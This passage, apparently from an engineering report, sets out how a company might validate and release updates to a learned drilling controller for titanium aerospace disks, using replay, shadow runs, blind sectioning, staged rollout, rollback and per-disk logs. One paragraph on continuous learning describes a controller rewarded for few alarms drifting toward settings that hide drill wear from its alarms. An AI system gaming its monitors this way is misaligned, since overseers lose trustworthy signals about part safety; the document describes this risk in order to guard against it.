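In the United States, an aviation version of the plan would probably need no new law. The company's process validation group could approve it as part of the manufacturing control plan, and the company could notify the FAA once, on adopting it. In Europe, where significant changes need prior approval, a plan the authority had accepted might save more time than in the United States. The Aerospace Industries Association's guidance on metal printing is already similar to part of this approach, since it ties requalification of a machine to software updates that could affect a key variable.

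### One update from start to finish

The plan in this example covers retraining on new data for the same alloy, drill, sensors and limits. The numbers are invented, as before.

The engineers start with logs of 4,800 holes drilled in 200 disks. They set aside 40 whole disks for testing, so that holes cut by one drill do not appear in both the training and test data. They leave out data from any machine that was out of calibration, and add recordings of deliberately provoked faults, which production logs rarely contain. Because version 3 chose the settings, the logs contain little data on settings it avoided, and cleaning cannot remove this bias.

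Next they replay the 40 test disks. Version 4 reads the recorded signals and makes 11,520 requests, about twelve per hole, which the engineers compare with version 3's. The replay takes almost no effort and quickly shows whether requests fall outside the window, jump suddenly or shift towards one corner. It is reliable only until the versions first differ. If version 4 had fed the drill at 0.13 millimetres instead of 0.10, the power would have been about 30 per cent higher than in the recording, and the vibration might have changed in ways nobody can calculate.

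Version 4 then runs on a production machine without controlling it. It receives live signals and logs its requests while version 3 drills the disks. Over 50 disks, this can expose delays, missing readings and differences between the training computer and the machine's computer. The connection must carry data only from the machine to version 4, so that a software error cannot pass a request from version 4 to the drill.

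Version 4 now cuts metal for the first time. Versions 1, 3 and 4 each drill 30 holes in titanium specimens, using new and worn drills, and metallurgists section the holes without knowing which version drilled them. The plan requires the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on any increase in the average depth of the distorted layer to be no more than 0.003 millimetres. Suppose the layer averages 0.009 millimetres with versions 1 and 3 and 0.010 with version 4. If individual holes vary with a standard deviation of 0.004, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.0017, so the upper bound is 0.0027 and version 4 passes against both earlier versions. A further update that added another 0.001 would pass against version 4 but fail against version 1, with a bound of 0.0037.

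An average can hide one very bad hole, so the plan also rejects a version if any hole has an overheated layer. But 30 clean holes show only that fewer than about 1 in 10 are damaged, so the company also repeats some of the provoked faults, such as lost coolant and chipped drills, with version 4 in control. Catching all 59 repeated faults supports a miss rate below 1 in 20, compared with below 1 in 100 for the 299 events in the original safety argument. To keep claiming the 1 in 100 figure, the company has to argue that the old results still apply because both versions respond to faults in nearly the same way. This is probably the most disputable step in the plan. A cautious reviewer would ask for all 299 events again whenever the replay shows that the versions differ much near an alarm.

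If version 4 passes, one machine uses it for four weeks and drills 20 disks, which the company keeps in its stores. Engineers section the disk with the most unusual log. The release stops if there are ten or more yellow alarms in the 480 holes. If version 4 had the same alarm rate as version 3, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of this happening. If version 4 doubled the alarm rate, the rule would stop the release only about half the time, so staying below ten alarms is weak evidence that the rate has not risen. Two more machines change over after four weeks, and the other three after eight. Each machine needs its own check, just as it needs its own monitor limits.

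The company must also be able to return to version 3. It keeps that version together with its signal filter, limiter and alarm settings, and changes versions only between disks. The plan names the events that trigger a return and who can order it. If the factory has replaced a sensor since version 3 last ran, version 3 has not been tested with the new sensor, and fixed settings are the safer fallback. Returning to version 3 protects only the disks drilled afterward.

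### A record for each serial number

To find those disks, the company needs a record under each serial number that is detailed enough to reconstruct every cut.

| Record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | File codes for the model, filter, limiter and alarm settings | Find every disk that one version drilled |
| Sensor data | Power, vibration, coolant flow and pressure throughout each hole, including gaps | Rerun the model on the same readings |
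| Commands | Feed and speed that the model requested, the limiter sent and the machine delivered | Separate model faults from machine faults |
| Limiter actions | Each request that the limiter changed, and the limit it met | Find holes where the model pushed against a limit |
| Alarms | Time, hole, signal and the operator's response | Find abnormal events and check what followed |

The record should also identify the machine, the drill, the number of holes that drill had cut and the date of the last sensor calibration. Because a learned controller is fixed, running the stored version on the stored readings should reproduce the logged requests exactly. If it does not, the version number or the log is wrong. The company can find such errors by checking a few disks a month.

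Recording peak power for each hole, as some manufacturers do, is not enough here, because a controller can mask drill wear by lowering the feed.

Suppose that six months after the first release, an engineer finds a fault in version 4. When the vibration sensor drops out briefly, the filter fills the gap with a zero, the model treats this as a very smooth cut, and it requests full speed even if the drill is worn. The engineers had removed gaps from the training and replay data, so neither could reveal the fault. Dropouts affect about 1 disk in 50, so the 50-disk trial run had a 36 per cent chance of containing none.

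Version 4 has drilled 620 disks, at five a week on each of six machines. If the company knew only which version drilled each disk, it would have to suspect all of them. Searching the sensor data for dropouts reduces the list to about 12, and the drill records show which of those were drilled with a worn drill. Pratt & Whitney had to suspect six years of metal powder because it could not narrow its problem down as far. The search works because this fault leaves a pattern in the logged signals. If version 4 damaged metal without leaving one, the company would have to suspect all 620 disks.

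A spindle fault usually affects one machine, and an engineer may notice that its results differ from the others'. A faulty model copied to six machines gives them all the same fault, so comparing their results won't reveal it. Releasing a model in stages limits the damage if the fault shows up soon. If the company had discovered a fault in week ten, the staged release would have produced 140 suspect disks, compared with 300 if all six machines had switched on the first day. Staging offers little protection from a fault that appears only as cracks years later.

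The company could train a separate version for each machine, which the FDA calls a local update. A training fault might then affect only one machine, but the company would have to section a set of holes for each of the six versions. An error in the common filter would still affect all six.

The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will rerun old patient data on an updated model, and what they will tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. Disk makers need to answer similar questions, because an improved model or monitor applied to old records could flag a disk that is already flying. That disk may be a quality escape, and the company should decide beforehand who will evaluate it.

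### Controllers that keep learning

Replay, trial running and sectioning take weeks, but a learning controller may change between one hole and the next, which leaves no time for these steps.

Saving a copy of the model after each of a disk's 24 holes would take little storage. A model with 100,000 parameters takes up about 0.4 megabytes, so the copies would add less than 10 megabytes per disk. An investigator could then identify exactly which version was used to drill each hole, but nobody would have tested those thousands of versions.

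The controller's training data is a harder problem, because the controller gets no feedback on the condition of the metal. If its training rewards fast drilling and few alarms, it may gradually find settings that keep a worn drill from triggering alarms, and every hole drilled without an alarm will reinforce those settings. Its choices also determine the data it learns from next, so an early error can grow. The FAA warns that learning systems may absorb anomalous or inaccurate information and lose performance. Controllers that start out identical on different machines will diverge, so "the previous version" will be different on each machine.

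The FDA is more open to continuous learning and will consider plans in which software updates itself. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the automatic changes. A limiter on feed and speed would be too weak a boundary for drilling, because the controller's response to a worn drill could still change within those limits.

A tighter boundary might work. The company could let the controller adjust only one number, such as a correction for drill wear between 0.95 and 1.05, and reset it to 1.00 with every new drill. Engineers could then test the controller at both ends of the range and at some values between, as they would for a validated window. This gives up most of the expected benefit of continuous learning, but metallurgists can check a controller this limited.

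The other route is to keep training the model on live data without letting it control the process. Every few months, the company freezes a copy and puts it through the plan, starting with version 5. The delay reduces productivity, but probably very little if drills, alloy and machines stay the same. If conditions change so quickly that a three-month-old model performs badly, the factory should first find out why, because the validated window may no longer describe the process either.
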